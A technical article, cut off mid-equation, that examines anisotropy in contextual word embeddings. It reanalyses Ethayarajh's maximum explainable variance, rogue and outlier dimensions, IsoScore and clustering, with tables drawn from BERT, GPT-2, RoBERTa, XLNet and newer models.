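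Another of their experiments tests how much the words of a sentence influence each other without relying on cosines. They trained a small classifier to identify a property of one word from the last-layer vector of another, using five-word sentences with a subject, a verb and an object. From the first word's vector, the classifier could tell whether the object at the end was animate in 94 per cent of test sentences with BERT-base and 99 per cent with the supervised contrastive Sheared-Llama, but only 54 per cent with the original Sheared-Llama, where the first word can't attend to the object. BERT and the supervised variant both pass information about the object to the first word, yet BERT's words have low cosines with each other in the late layers, while the variant's words converge. A word's vector can evidently encode a lot about neighbouring words without becoming similar to their vectors.

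## The claim that a static vector explains under five per cent of the variance

Ethayarajh's third measure, maximum explainable variance (MEV), indicates how well one fixed vector could replace all of a word's contextual vectors. He concludes that a static embedding explains, on average, less than 5 per cent of the variance in those vectors in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. But his formula for MEV should give much larger values.

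### Maximum explainable variance

Let v₁ to vₙ be a word's vectors in some layer. Choose the direction a, a vector of length 1, that makes the sum Σ (a · vᵢ)² as large as possible. This largest sum is σ₁², the square of the first singular value of the word's occurrence matrix, which simply lists the vectors side by side. The next squared singular value is the largest such sum for a direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Together they add up to the total squared length of the vectors. The measure is

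MEV(w) = σ₁² / Σᵢ σᵢ².

For the two vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the best direction lies halfway between them. Their squared projections onto it sum to 49, and their squared lengths sum to 50, so the MEV is 49/50, or 0.98.

Ethayarajh offers MEV as an upper bound on how well a static embedding could do, and for the formula as printed this is correct. The fixed vector with the smallest average squared distance from v₁ to vₙ is their mean. It accounts for a share of the squared length equal to

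‖v̄‖² / (average of ‖vᵢ‖²).

MEV can't be lower than this share, because it allows each occurrence its own multiple of the chosen direction.

The baseline is the same statistic for a random sample of word occurrences, and Ethayarajh subtracts it from the raw value. The adjusted average was below 5 per cent in every layer of all three models. Even the raw average was below 5 per cent in ELMo and BERT, but in GPT-2 it was around 30 per cent in layers 2 to 11, which he attributes to the model's extreme anisotropy. He concludes that static embeddings would be poor replacements for contextual ones even in the best case, and that the models do not assign each word one of a finite number of sense vectors.

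### What the formula implies

If a word's vectors all have length 1, its MEV cannot be lower than its raw self-similarity S. Write the vectors as u₁ to uₙ, their mean as ū, and the direction of that mean as a. Then:

1. σ₁² ≥ Σ (a · uᵢ)², because σ₁² is the largest such sum for any direction.
2. Σ (a · uᵢ)² ≥ n (a · ū)² = n‖ū‖², because an average of squares is at least the square of the average.
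3. Σ σᵢ² = n, so MEV ≥ ‖ū‖² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) S ≥ S.

The problem is clearest in ELMo's input layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence, so S is 1 and MEV must also be 1. The Stanford AI Lab post likewise gives 100 per cent as the expected value for a word without contextualisation. Yet the 2019 paper puts the raw average below 5 per cent in all layers of ELMo, apparently including this one.

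BERT's figures don't fit either. Average self-similarity, weighted by occurrence, is at least B, which is 0.506 in BERT's layer 11 on Wikipedia text. The average MEV there should therefore be above 50 per cent. BERT's vectors differ in length, but too little to reduce 50 per cent to 5.

In GPT-2, Ethayarajh's own B of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 would imply an MEV of at least 60 per cent, twice what he reports. This comparison is weaker, because GPT-2's vectors can differ greatly in length.

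The number of contexts also limits how low a word's MEV can be. A word with n occurrences has at most n nonzero singular values, so the square of the largest must be at least 1/n of the sum of the squares. The 2019 data include words with as few as five contexts, whose MEV is at least 20 per cent in any model. The average can fall below 5 per cent only if words with more than 20 contexts dominate the sample, which they might if Ethayarajh sampled occurrences rather than distinct words.

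### How much a word's mean accounts for

In *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) published figures that let us calculate a lower bound on MEV without assuming that the vectors have equal lengths. They ran BERT and other models on about 739,000 sentences from a collection of books. For each token, they split the average squared length of its vectors into the squared length of their mean and the variance around that mean. The table shows five of the 34 tokens they list for layer 6 of uncased BERT-base.

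| Token | Occurrences | Average squared length | Squared length of mean | Variance | Mean's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| once | 5,022 | 494.1 | 239.9 | 254.2 | 49% |
| had | 56,623 | 454.8 | 245.7 | 209.1 | 54% |
| department | 233 | 487.0 | 303.7 | 183.3 | 62% |
| because | 8,484 | 471.2 | 334.7 | 136.5 | 71% |
| winked | 229 | 485.6 | 404.5 | 81.1 | 83% |

Among the 34 tokens, "once" has the lowest share and "winked" the highest, and the average is 67 per cent. The printed formula would give each token an MEV of at least 49 per cent.

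Part of each share comes from the common mean vector. B is 0.382 in BERT's layer 6 on Wikipedia text. Subtracting that as a rough baseline leaves about 10 per cent for "once", 45 per cent for "winked" and 29 per cent on average. These results are approximate because the shares and B come from different texts, but they are all well above 5 per cent.

### Removing the word's mean first

Ethayarajh defines MEV using the terms "variance" and "principal component", which usually refer to data with the mean already subtracted. If one first subtracts a word's mean vector from its contextual vectors, the formula gives the share of their spread that lies along the widest axis. This share leaves out what the mean accounts for, which is most of what a static embedding could explain.

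Suppose a word has 50 vectors, each with 10 as its first coordinate, either 1 or −1 in one of 25 other coordinates, and 0 in the rest. Every combination occurs once. Most pairs of these vectors have a cosine of 0.99, so a single fixed vector could replace them all with little loss. The uncentred MEV is also 0.99. After the mean is subtracted, the remaining variance is divided equally among 25 directions, and the MEV falls to 0.04.

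A word whose vectors hardly change between contexts can therefore still have a centred value below 5 per cent. For "winked", such a value would mean only that no single axis holds more than 5 per cent of the variance, which is just 17 per cent of the squared length. It would not be an upper bound on how well a static embedding could do.

It is unclear from the paper whether Ethayarajh centred the vectors. The printed formula doesn't include centring, and his reason for subtracting a baseline suggests that he did not do it, since a shared direction inflates the first component mainly when the mean is still included. However, he describes the sample figures with his published code, which are not adjusted for the baseline, as "so high", and this is hard to reconcile with raw averages below 5 per cent in two of the three models. Centring would not neatly explain ELMo's input layer either, because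 all the residuals there would be zero and the formula would become 0/0. The cause of the mismatch is unknown.

The conclusion about sense vectors is better supported. If a word had k fixed vectors, one per sense, its occurrence matrix would have at most k nonzero singular values, or k − 1 after centring. An MEV below 5 per cent would then require more than 20 sense vectors, so the figure is evidence against a small fixed set of them under either reading.

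The low figure is weaker evidence against loose clusters than against tight ones. Suppose a word has two equally common senses, and the direction separating them accounts for 5 per cent of the centred variance, while the rest is spread evenly over 100 other directions. Each of those directions accounts for just under 1 per cent, so the gap between the senses would be wide compared with the variation along any other direction. A classifier could tell the senses apart quite well even though the first component explains very little of the variance.

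### The 2024 replication

Haket and Daniels also calculated MEV for their 24 words, using BERT's last layer. They report "strong agreement" with Ethayarajh that static embeddings would be poor substitutes. They say they used the *centred* occurrence matrix, although they otherwise follow his definitions closely.

| Word | MEV, centred | Self-similarity minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| duty | 0.06 | 0.17 |
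| planet | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| marriage | 0.06 | 0.31 |

These numbers are consistent only if the vectors were centred. Raw self-similarity is at least as high as the adjusted score, so an uncentred MEV for "marriage" would be at least about 0.31. The replication confirms that BERT's vectors for a word vary in many directions, with no dominant axis. But it doesn't test the 2019 formula as printed, and a centred MEV of 0.06 gives no reason to think that a static embedding would be a poor substitute.

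The low values limit how much of the variance Haket and Daniels's maps of word use can show. Haket and Daniels reduce the vectors of "planet" to two principal components, then group them. If the first component holds 9 per cent of the variance, the second holds at most 9 per cent, so a map with four clusters shows at most 18 per cent of the variance in the word's vectors.

### The average and the first principal component

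Ethayarajh also used the first principal component of each word's vectors as a static embedding. This may differ very little from averaging the vectors. Wang, Dong and Shang (2021), in *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?*, compared the directions of the average and the first component in 4,000 sentences from each of three collections of text. For the last-layer vectors of the tokens in a BERT sentence, the cosine between the two was about 0.999, ignoring its sign, and no sentence fell below 0.985. The match was nearly as close when they grouped random tokens from different sentences, and it held in the last few layers of untrained models.

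This result would be very surprising if Wang and colleagues had subtracted the mean vector, since the widest axis of the residuals has no particular reason to point along the mean. They describe the vectors as "mean-shifted", but in their derivation they subtract the average of each token vector's own coordinates, a single number, from that vector. They don't subtract the mean vector.

Their explanation uses the inner products between the tokens. Let a be the typical squared length of a vector and b the typical inner product of two different ones (both divided by the number of coordinates minus 1). If b is positive and similar for all pairs, the strongest component weights every token equally, which is the same as averaging them. For L tokens, it accounts for

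(a + (L − 1)b) / (La)

of the total squared length. Wang and colleagues estimate a at 0.2857 and b at 0.1100 for BERT. With a thousand tokens, the share is 39 per cent. This is, in effect, an estimate of the uncentred baseline for MEV in BERT's last layer, and it is close to the B of 0.370 measured on Wikipedia text. On the printed formula, then, even a random collection of tokens would have an MEV about eight times the ceiling that Ethayarajh reports for single words.

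They did not test sets of vectors for a single word, but their argument should still apply, because a word's vectors are usually more alike than randomly chosen ones. If Ethayarajh computed his new embeddings without centring, they would then be close to plain averages of each word's vectors. With centring, each embedding would be the axis along which the word's vectors vary most, and there is no obvious reason for that axis to capture the word's meaning.

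### The benchmark scores

Ethayarajh tested the first-component embeddings on nine standard benchmarks, where higher scores are better. He compared them with GloVe and with FastText, which extends word2vec by also using the letter sequences inside words.

| Benchmark | GloVe | FastText | BERT layer 1 | BERT layer 12 | GPT-2 layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex999 (similarity) | 0.194 | 0.239 | 0.315 | 0.233 | 0.174 |
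| MEN (similarity) | 0.216 | 0.239 | 0.200 | 0.082 | 0.012 |
| WS353 (similarity) | 0.339 | 0.432 | 0.394 | 0.325 | 0.176 |
| RW (rare words) | 0.127 | 0.176 | 0.208 | 0.144 | 0.183 |
| Google (analogies) | 0.189 | 0.203 | 0.236 | 0.184 | 0.052 |
| MSR (analogies) | 0.312 | 0.289 | 0.389 | 0.307 | 0.081 |
| SemEval-2012 (relations) | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.166 | 0.144 | 0.033 |
| BLESS (categories) | 0.390 | 0.375 | 0.365 | 0.360 | 0.220 |
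| AP (categories) | 0.308 | 0.291 | 0.321 | 0.294 | 0.184 |

BERT's layer 1 beats both GloVe and FastText on six of the nine tests, as does layer 2. Layers 11 and 12 each beat both on only one. Ethayarajh writes that the other layers of BERT and ELMo also outperform GloVe and FastText on most benchmarks, but BERT's upper layers do not in these scores.

The 2019 comparison reports low scores for the older methods. Gupta and Jaggi (2021), in *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models*, report SimLex999 scores of 0.376 for GloVe and 0.416 for FastText, both higher than the 0.315 that the 2019 comparison reports for BERT's layer 1. The reason for the gap is not established, but the two studies may have used different versions of the vectors or handled missing words differently.

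BERT also leads on SimLex999 in the newer study. Gupta and Jaggi averaged each word's BERT vectors over a large Wikipedia corpus, and the averages from layer 3 scored 0.520. A carefully tuned skip-gram model that they trained on the same corpus scored 0.406. Over five similarity tests, however, the two were almost level, at 0.543 for the BERT averages and 0.541 for skip-gram. BERT was clearly better on SimLex999 and a similar test for verbs, but skip-gram was better on the other three.

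Ethayarajh suggests that upper layers and GPT-2 do worse because their vectors are more context-specific. Alternatively, the common mean vector may interfere. In a layer with a high B, an uncentred first component points largely in the direction that all words share, so less of it is specific to the word. On Wikipedia text, B is 0.626 in GPT-2's layer 1 and 0.154 in BERT's, so the scores can't separate the two explanations.

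The benchmarks present words in isolation, so they cannot measure what is lost when one vector replaces a word's many contextual vectors. They do support the more modest claim that one vector per word from BERT's lower layers retains enough of the word's meaning to compete with embeddings designed to be static.

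## Whether the cone belongs to the whole space or to a few coordinates

The common mean vector affects every measure discussed so far, but a layer's 768 coordinates can produce a high average cosine in different ways. Every coordinate might have a mean slightly away from zero, or one coordinate might have a huge value for all words while the other 767 vary freely. Timkey and van Schijndel examined GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet and found that one to five coordinates usually dominate the cosine. These coordinates, which they call rogue dimensions, have means far from zero and very large variances.

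### One term per coordinate

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate. For vectors u and v, coordinate i contributes

uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The vectors u = (10, 1, 0) and v = (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 100/101, about 0.99, and all of it comes from the first coordinate. Without that coordinate, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles.

The coordinates' average contributions over random pairs add up to the random baseline B. Timkey and van Schijndel calculated each coordinate's share of B from the same Wikipedia pairs they used to measure B.

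| Vectors | B | Largest share | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.484 | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
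| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 9.6% | 9.5% |

If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would contribute 0.13 per cent. In XLNet's last layer, the top coordinate averages 180, while the others average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

The shares also give the direction of the cone's axis, which is the direction of the mean of the scaled vectors. B is the squared length of that mean, so a coordinate's share of B is the squared cosine of the angle between the cone's axis and that coordinate's axis. The angle to the nearest coordinate axis is about 20 degrees in BERT's layer 11, under 4 degrees in XLNet's layer 11, and about 29 degrees in GPT-2's layer 12.

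When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five coordinates with the largest contributions, B fell to 0.25 or less. They report this for every layer of every model, but it probably holds only for the contextual layers. In GPT-2's input layer, the five largest shares add up to at most 26 per cent, so removing those coordinates would leave B at roughly 0.36 or more. That layer, in which neighbouring words have no influence, is thus the best candidate for a cone that involves much of the space.

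The vectors still point slightly in a common direction in the other coordinates. In BERT's layer 11, these coordinates together contribute 0.059 to B. If the top coordinate had the same value in every scaled vector, removing it would leave an average cosine of 0.059/0.553, or about 0.11, which is close to the averages for Word2Vec and GloVe.

### Which pairs look similar

A coordinate that added the same amount to every cosine would do little harm. B would rise, but the pairs with the highest cosines would still be those most alike in the other coordinates. To test for this, Timkey and van Schijndel computed the cosines of the same pairs with and without the top coordinates, then squared the correlation between the two sets to get r², the share of the variance in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates can explain.

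| Vectors | r² without one coordinate | r² without three |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 4 | 0.459 | 0.449 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| RoBERTa, layer 1 | 0.509 | 0.264 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 4 | 0.983 | 0.978 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Word2Vec | 0.998 | 0.993 |
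| GloVe | 0.987 | 0.954 |

In BERT's layer 11, a pair's cosine is almost useless for predicting how similar the two vectors are in the other 767 coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel describe this as a problem of the later layers, but in RoBERTa it is already severe in layer 1, and in BERT one coordinate accounts for more than half the variance by layer 4. (They also give results for removing five coordinates. In every layer of every transformer these match the results for three to the third decimal, so one set is probably a copy of the other.)

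A coordinate doesn't need an unusual variance to have this effect. Suppose its values have mean μ and standard deviation σ. For two random tokens, the product of the two values has variance

2μ²σ² + σ⁴.

A coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 contributes a variance of 201 to the inner product of two independently drawn vectors if its mean is 10, and a variance of 1 if its mean is 0. The off-centre coordinate adds as much variance as about 200 ordinary ones, although its own values vary no more than theirs.

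Distances, unlike cosines, don't depend on the mean, so comparing the two helps to separate a large mean from a large variance. In BERT's last layer, distances hardly change when Timkey and van Schijndel remove the coordinate with the largest variance (r² is 0.990), so the problem with cosine there probably comes from a large mean. In GPT-2's last layer, removing three coordinates lowers r² for distances to 0.333, so their variance must be very large too. The same is true to some extent of BERT's layer 11, where removing one coordinate lowers r² to 0.434. The published distance results for RoBERTa and XLNet are identical to the cosine results in all 13 layers, which looks like a copying error, so the distance results are not safe to use.

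If this explanation is right, subtracting the mean should correct the cosines in BERT's last layer but not in GPT-2's. Comparing the cosines with human judgements can test this.

### Agreement with human judgements

Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. They then compared the cosines of 4,577 word pairs with human ratings of how similar or related the words are, using four collections of ratings. They tried four corrections:

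- Mean subtraction removes the common mean vector.
- Standardisation subtracts the mean and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates have the same variance.
- All-but-the-top, Mu and Viswanath's method, here removes seven principal components as well as the mean.
- Rank correlation replaces the values in each vector with their ranks, so that a value of 180 counts only as the largest of 768.

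Standardisation worked best, giving higher agreement than the original vectors in every layer except BERT's early ones. Rank correlation helped in every layer of every model, though often by less. Mean subtraction helped a lot in most layers but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, as the explanation above predicts for GPT-2. All-but-the-top generally worked well but failed in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing only one component worked better for RoBERTa, but removing any number of components didn't help much in GPT-2's last layer.

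In *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021) tested similar corrections on the same four kinds of model, using seven sets of similarity ratings and three sets of analogies. Standardisation and all-but-the-top again helped most, and combining them gave the best results. The upper layers gained most, but standardisation didn't help in BERT's lower layers or RoBERTa's last two. Rescaling every coordinate to run from 0 to 1 gave worse results than no correction.

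Both studies found that after correction the upper layers match human ratings about as well as the middle ones, or better. Researchers had thought that the last layers lose general word meaning as they specialise in prediction. It seems that the meaning is still there but cosine similarity mostly reflects something else. These results don't show how contextual the vectors are, because averaging a word's vectors over hundreds of sentences discards most of what each sentence contributed.

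### The 2019 measures without five coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel also repeated Ethayarajh's measurements of self-similarity and intra-sentence similarity, first with all coordinates and then without the top five. With all coordinates, occurrences of one word in the upper layers of GPT-2 and XLNet were no more alike than random words. Without the top five, self-similarity was clearly above the baseline in every layer of all four models. They conclude that every layer retains information about word identity, and that the upper layers do not replace it with extremely contextual vectors.

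Part of the increase comes from the higher ceiling on adjusted self-similarity, which rises from 0.115 to at least 0.75 in GPT-2's last layer. But if a word's occurrences had nothing in common beyond what random words share, their adjusted score would be close to 0 whatever the ceiling. The new scores are not close to 0, which rules out the most literal reading of the 2019 result, that GPT-2's last layer is almost maximally context-specific.

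However, the removed coordinates do carry one kind of context. Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions often have distinctive values for the first token of an input or for full stops. Removing a coordinate that marks first position therefore makes the vector for "dog" at the start of an input more similar to its vectors elsewhere, though few people would call the lost difference contextual meaning.

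Intra-sentence similarity rose from layer to layer much more steadily without the five coordinates, whereas in the 2019 study it fell in BERT. Comparing each word with a mean that includes it inflates the new scores too. But for ten-word sentences of unrelated words with vectors of equal length, this adds between 0.32 and 0.34 for any B from 0 to 0.25, so it can't produce much of a rise by itself. Words in a sentence probably become more alike in the upper layers of these models, at least outside the few coordinates that dominate cosine similarity. For longer sentences the inflation depends more on B, so the evidence is strongest if B stays nearly constant across layers, as Timkey and van Schijndel report.

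### How much the models rely on these coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether a coordinate that dominates cosine similarity also dominates the model's predictions. They set one coordinate to zero in one of each model's last four layers and measured the change in the predicted word probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They averaged the divergence over about 10,000 predictions.

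The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity, called rogue dimensions, did not dominate the models' predictions. Zeroing one often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary dimension did, but not in proportion to its share of the cosine. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing them changed the predictions very little. The mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer.

This seems to conflict with *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021), which found that removing a few coordinates can ruin a model. Each BERT layer ends with a normalisation that multiplies every coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. In BERT-base, two coordinates had both extreme scales and extreme shifts in at least half the layers. Kovaleva and colleagues set the scales and shifts of these two coordinates to zero in all 12 layers, which changes only 48 of the model's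 110 million parameters.

BERT's loss in predicting hidden words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, whereas removing two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the rise to 4.53 is like going from choosing among 10 equally likely words to choosing among 93. RoBERTa's loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, BERT lost up to 44.1 points. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) replicated the effect with five training runs. BERT's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5 to 58.4 per cent, but did not change when two random coordinates were removed.

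The experiments are compatible because their interventions differ. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed a coordinate in one late layer, where few or no later layers depend on it. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed theirs in every layer, so each layer received input unlike anything in its training and passed the error on. The two studies also used different criteria to choose coordinates, and these may select different ones.

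Kovaleva and colleagues also removed the coordinates before fine-tuning, the further training that adapts BERT to a task. The largest loss with both removed was then 2.9 points, so the network could evidently adapt when it was fine-tuned without them. The severe damage therefore doesn't mean that the coordinates hold much irreplaceable information. A model can rely on a large, nearly constant value that carries little information about any particular word.

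### Information in the outliers

Puccetti and colleagues found that BERT's two outlier coordinates vary systematically with the input. Their size correlated with how often a token occurs in text like BERT's training data, far more strongly than the size of random coordinates did. The correlation was highest in the middle layers for one coordinate and in the early layers for the other. Without the two coordinates, BERT predicted common words too often and rare words too seldom. In the example they plotted, BERT also stopped attending to special tokens and punctuation, which normally receive much of its attention.

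Frequency matters for self-similarity because every occurrence of a word shares that word's frequency, while random words usually differ in frequency. A coordinate that tracks frequency can make occurrences of "mouse" resemble each other, as well as occurrences of unrelated words that are about as common. Frequency helps predict words, but most people who use cosine similarity to compare meanings aren't trying to compare frequency.

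Coordinates with large variance can also carry information about a task. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) tests whether a single coordinate of a sentence's vector, together with one threshold, can classify the sentence. Coordinates with more variance generally did better. On a task about whether a passage answers a question, BERT's largest outlier performed 22.26 per cent worse than the full vector, but the fifth largest only 0.56 per cent worse. In a few cases, one coordinate did better than the full vector.

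These sentence vectors come from models applied to particular classification tasks, so the result may not carry over to the word vectors that Ethayarajh measured. Still, it suggests that deleting every high-variance coordinate as noise is risky. Standardisation is safer in this respect because it reduces their weight without discarding their information.

### Is the cone an artefact?

Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is an artefact of cosine's sensitivity to a few coordinates and "not a global property of the space". The measurements support part of this conclusion.

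In BERT's layer 11, the vectors lean towards a common direction, even though their mean lies almost entirely on one coordinate. The angles between them are therefore smaller than they would otherwise be, and cosine similarity measures those angles correctly.

The number of coordinates involved also doesn't affect the shape of the cone. A cone has a single axis, and we can rotate the space until that axis lies along one coordinate or has equal components along all 768. Rotation leaves every length and angle unchanged, so B stays the same, but the largest share of B from a single coordinate can be anything from 0.13 to 100 per cent.

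The choice of coordinates matters for understanding the network because BERT's normalisation step scales and shifts each coordinate separately. It also makes the cone easy to remove, since one can delete a coordinate without knowing anything about the others. The cone is still real, and these facts describe how the model produces it.

The average cosine similarity in XLNet's layer 11 is 0.98 because all words have nearly the same value on one very large coordinate. The other 767 coordinates can still distinguish them, so a high average cosine does not show that the vectors are similar in every coordinate. The r² values are the best evidence for this, whether or not one calls the cone an artefact.

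### Three properties called anisotropy

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use "anisotropy" for at least three properties:

- An off-centre mean: the vectors share a direction, as seen from the origin. B measures this.
- Unequal variance: the vectors vary much more along some directions than along others.
- Clustering: the vectors form separate groups with gaps between them.

Rudman and colleagues reserve the word for unequal variance, which they measure with a score called IsoScore. One first finds the principal components of the vectors and the variance along each, λ₁ to λₙ. The published formula then has several steps, which reduce algebraically to

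k = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²),
IsoScore = (k − 1) / (n − 1).

Here k is the effective number of dimensions. If m of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, k is m. With variances of 3 and 1 in two dimensions, k is 16/10 = 1.6 and the IsoScore is 0.6. The score is 1 if all the variances are equal and 0 if only one is above zero. The mean doesn't appear in the formula.

Four artificial sets of vectors illustrate how the properties come apart. The values follow from the definitions.

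| Set of vectors | Average cosine | IsoScore | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A round cloud far from the origin | near 1 | 1 | none |
| A long, thin cloud centred on the origin | 0 | near 0 | none |
| Ten tight bundles at right angles to each other, in 768 dimensions | 0.1 | 0.01 | ten |
| Four tight bundles at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) | 0 | 1 | four |

Rudman and colleagues object that subtracting the mean is enough to make embeddings look isotropic by their average cosine, B. This is a sound objection to using B to measure variance, but not to using it to measure a shared direction, which is what the narrow-cone finding is about.

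Rudman and colleagues computed IsoScore for Wikipedia tokens in BERT, GPT-2, the original GPT, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. All the scores were below 0.18, and they didn't fall significantly from lower to upper layers. In 768 dimensions, a score of 0.18 corresponds to a k of about 139, where k is the approximate number of dimensions used evenly. They write that GPT and GPT-2 don't use even one dimension evenly, which presumably means that k is close to 1, its minimum. The increase in anisotropy towards the upper layers that Ethayarajh reported therefore seems to reflect a change in the mean rather than in the spread around it.

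A single coordinate can dominate IsoScore, just as Timkey and van Schijndel found with cosine similarity. If 767 coordinates have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 1,000, k is 3.1 and the IsoScore is 0.003, even though the space is perfectly isotropic apart from that one coordinate. A low score for GPT-2 therefore doesn't prove that the model leaves most of its dimensions unused.

Rudman and colleagues also found much lower average cosines than earlier studies. They suggest that sampling noise explains the difference, since they drew 250,000 pairs and Ethayarajh drew only about 1,000. That seems unlikely, because the standard error for 1,000 independent pairs is only about 0.01. Differences in the text or in how the studies extracted the vectors are more plausible causes.

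### Isotropy within clusters

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* that the vectors in these models are isotropic within individual clusters. They found isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces on which the vectors lie. A layer made up of several round clusters would look very uneven as a whole, even though the vectors in each cluster spread evenly around its centre.

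*A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) supports this for some models. It divided the vectors into clusters with k-means and subtracted each cluster's own mean. BERT and RoBERTa were then almost isotropic, but GPT-2 was still far from it, contrary to what Cai and colleagues had reported. The paper suggests that the results may differ because Cai and colleagues used cosine similarity.

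The explanation is plausible because, after centring, the average cosine doesn't distinguish a long, thin cluster from a round one. The evidence for isotropy within clusters is therefore reasonably good for BERT and RoBERTa but weak for GPT-2, where a few coordinates have very large variance.

Mickus and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that a set of vectors can't both be isotropic and contain well-defined clusters. They compare IsoScore with the silhouette score, a measure of clustering that is high when points are close to their own group and far from the nearest other group. In their view, a high IsoScore requires large distances between all points, including those in the same group, so both scores can be at their best only if every point is its own group.

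They then trained sets of vectors for four classification tasks, adjusting the vectors directly over 1,000 steps. IsoScore fell as the vectors became better clustered. The correlation between IsoScore and the clustering score was −0.81 for classifying opinions as positive or negative, −0.88 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, −0.95 for parts of speech and −0.98 for broad categories of word meaning.

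The experiments are convincing for these tasks, but the general claim is too strong. The four bundles in the table above are perfect clusters and still have an IsoScore of 1, because IsoScore depends only on the relative sizes of the variances, not on how large the distances are. The same construction works in 768 dimensions with 1,536 bundles, one at each end of every coordinate axis.

Clusters conflict with isotropy when there are few of them. The centres of two clusters lie on one line, so if the clusters are tight, nearly all the variance lies along that line. Ten clusters can spread their centres over at most nine dimensions. A classifier with two or three labels has few clusters, which fits Mickus and Attieh's results. A layer with thousands of word clusters can still be isotropic. A low IsoScore alone doesn't show that a model's vectors form clusters, and clusters don't guarantee a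 low IsoScore.

### Cosine and IsoScore on the same vectors

*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* computes both measures for 30 languages in nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It calculates IsoScore from 5,000 tokens per language in each layer, then correlates both measures with the amount of web text available in each language.

The table gives the rank correlations for four of the models. If low cosines and high IsoScores indicated the same property, these correlations should have opposite signs.

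| Model | Cosine, middle layer | IsoScore, middle layer | Cosine, last layer | IsoScore, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.93 | 0.06 | −0.95 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.89 | −0.17 | −0.58 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.47 | 0.83 | −0.42 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.71 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last layer, the signs are opposite in all nine models. Languages with more text have lower average cosines and more even variance. With 30 languages, a correlation below about 0.36 could easily be chance, so the result for Gemma 3 12B is in doubt, but the overall pattern is not.

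The two measures often disagree in the middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine falls steeply as the amount of text increases, but IsoScore is almost unrelated to the amount of text. In Gemma 3 1B, both measures increase with the amount of text, so the vectors of better-resourced languages are more anisotropic by cosine but less anisotropic by IsoScore. Only two of the nine models, the larger Gemmas, show the pattern expected if the measures agreed, with cosine and IsoScore clearly correlated with the amount of text in opposite directions.

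The study also changed the measures directly by continuing to train each model on ten African languages, one at a time, with a last-layer penalty on either high cosines or low IsoScores. The cosine penalty reduced the average cosine in every model. The largest reduction was 0.691, in Qwen3 8B, where IsoScore stayed the same to three decimals. In the other eight models, IsoScore fell by 0.011 at most. This would be expected if training had mainly reduced the common mean and left the spread around it unchanged.

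Penalizing low IsoScores changed cosine similarity little more than ordinary continued training did. This is a weaker test, because the penalty raised IsoScore by only 0.001 to 0.029, and a larger change in the variances might well have affected the cosines.

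## Where the cone comes from and whether removing it helps

Ethayarajh's suggestion that contextualisation produces the cone can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-2 already has a cone in its input layer.

The cone in GPT-2's later layers points in a different direction, though. GPT-2 adds each layer's output to its input, so each coordinate keeps its identity through the network and we can compare the cone's axis in different layers. In Timkey and van Schijndel's measurements, the three largest coordinates hold about 16 per cent of the axis's squared length in layer 0, before any context is added, and 81 per cent in layer 11. Two axes with such different shares must be at least 40 degrees apart, and the two cones may well have different causes.

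### The push on rare tokens

The best-known explanation starts from the way a language model learns to predict. The model compares its final hidden vector h with an output vector wₖ for every token k in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the inner products h · wₖ into probabilities pₖ that add up to 1. Each training step then changes the output vectors by

Δwₖ = −η (pₖ − tₖ) h,

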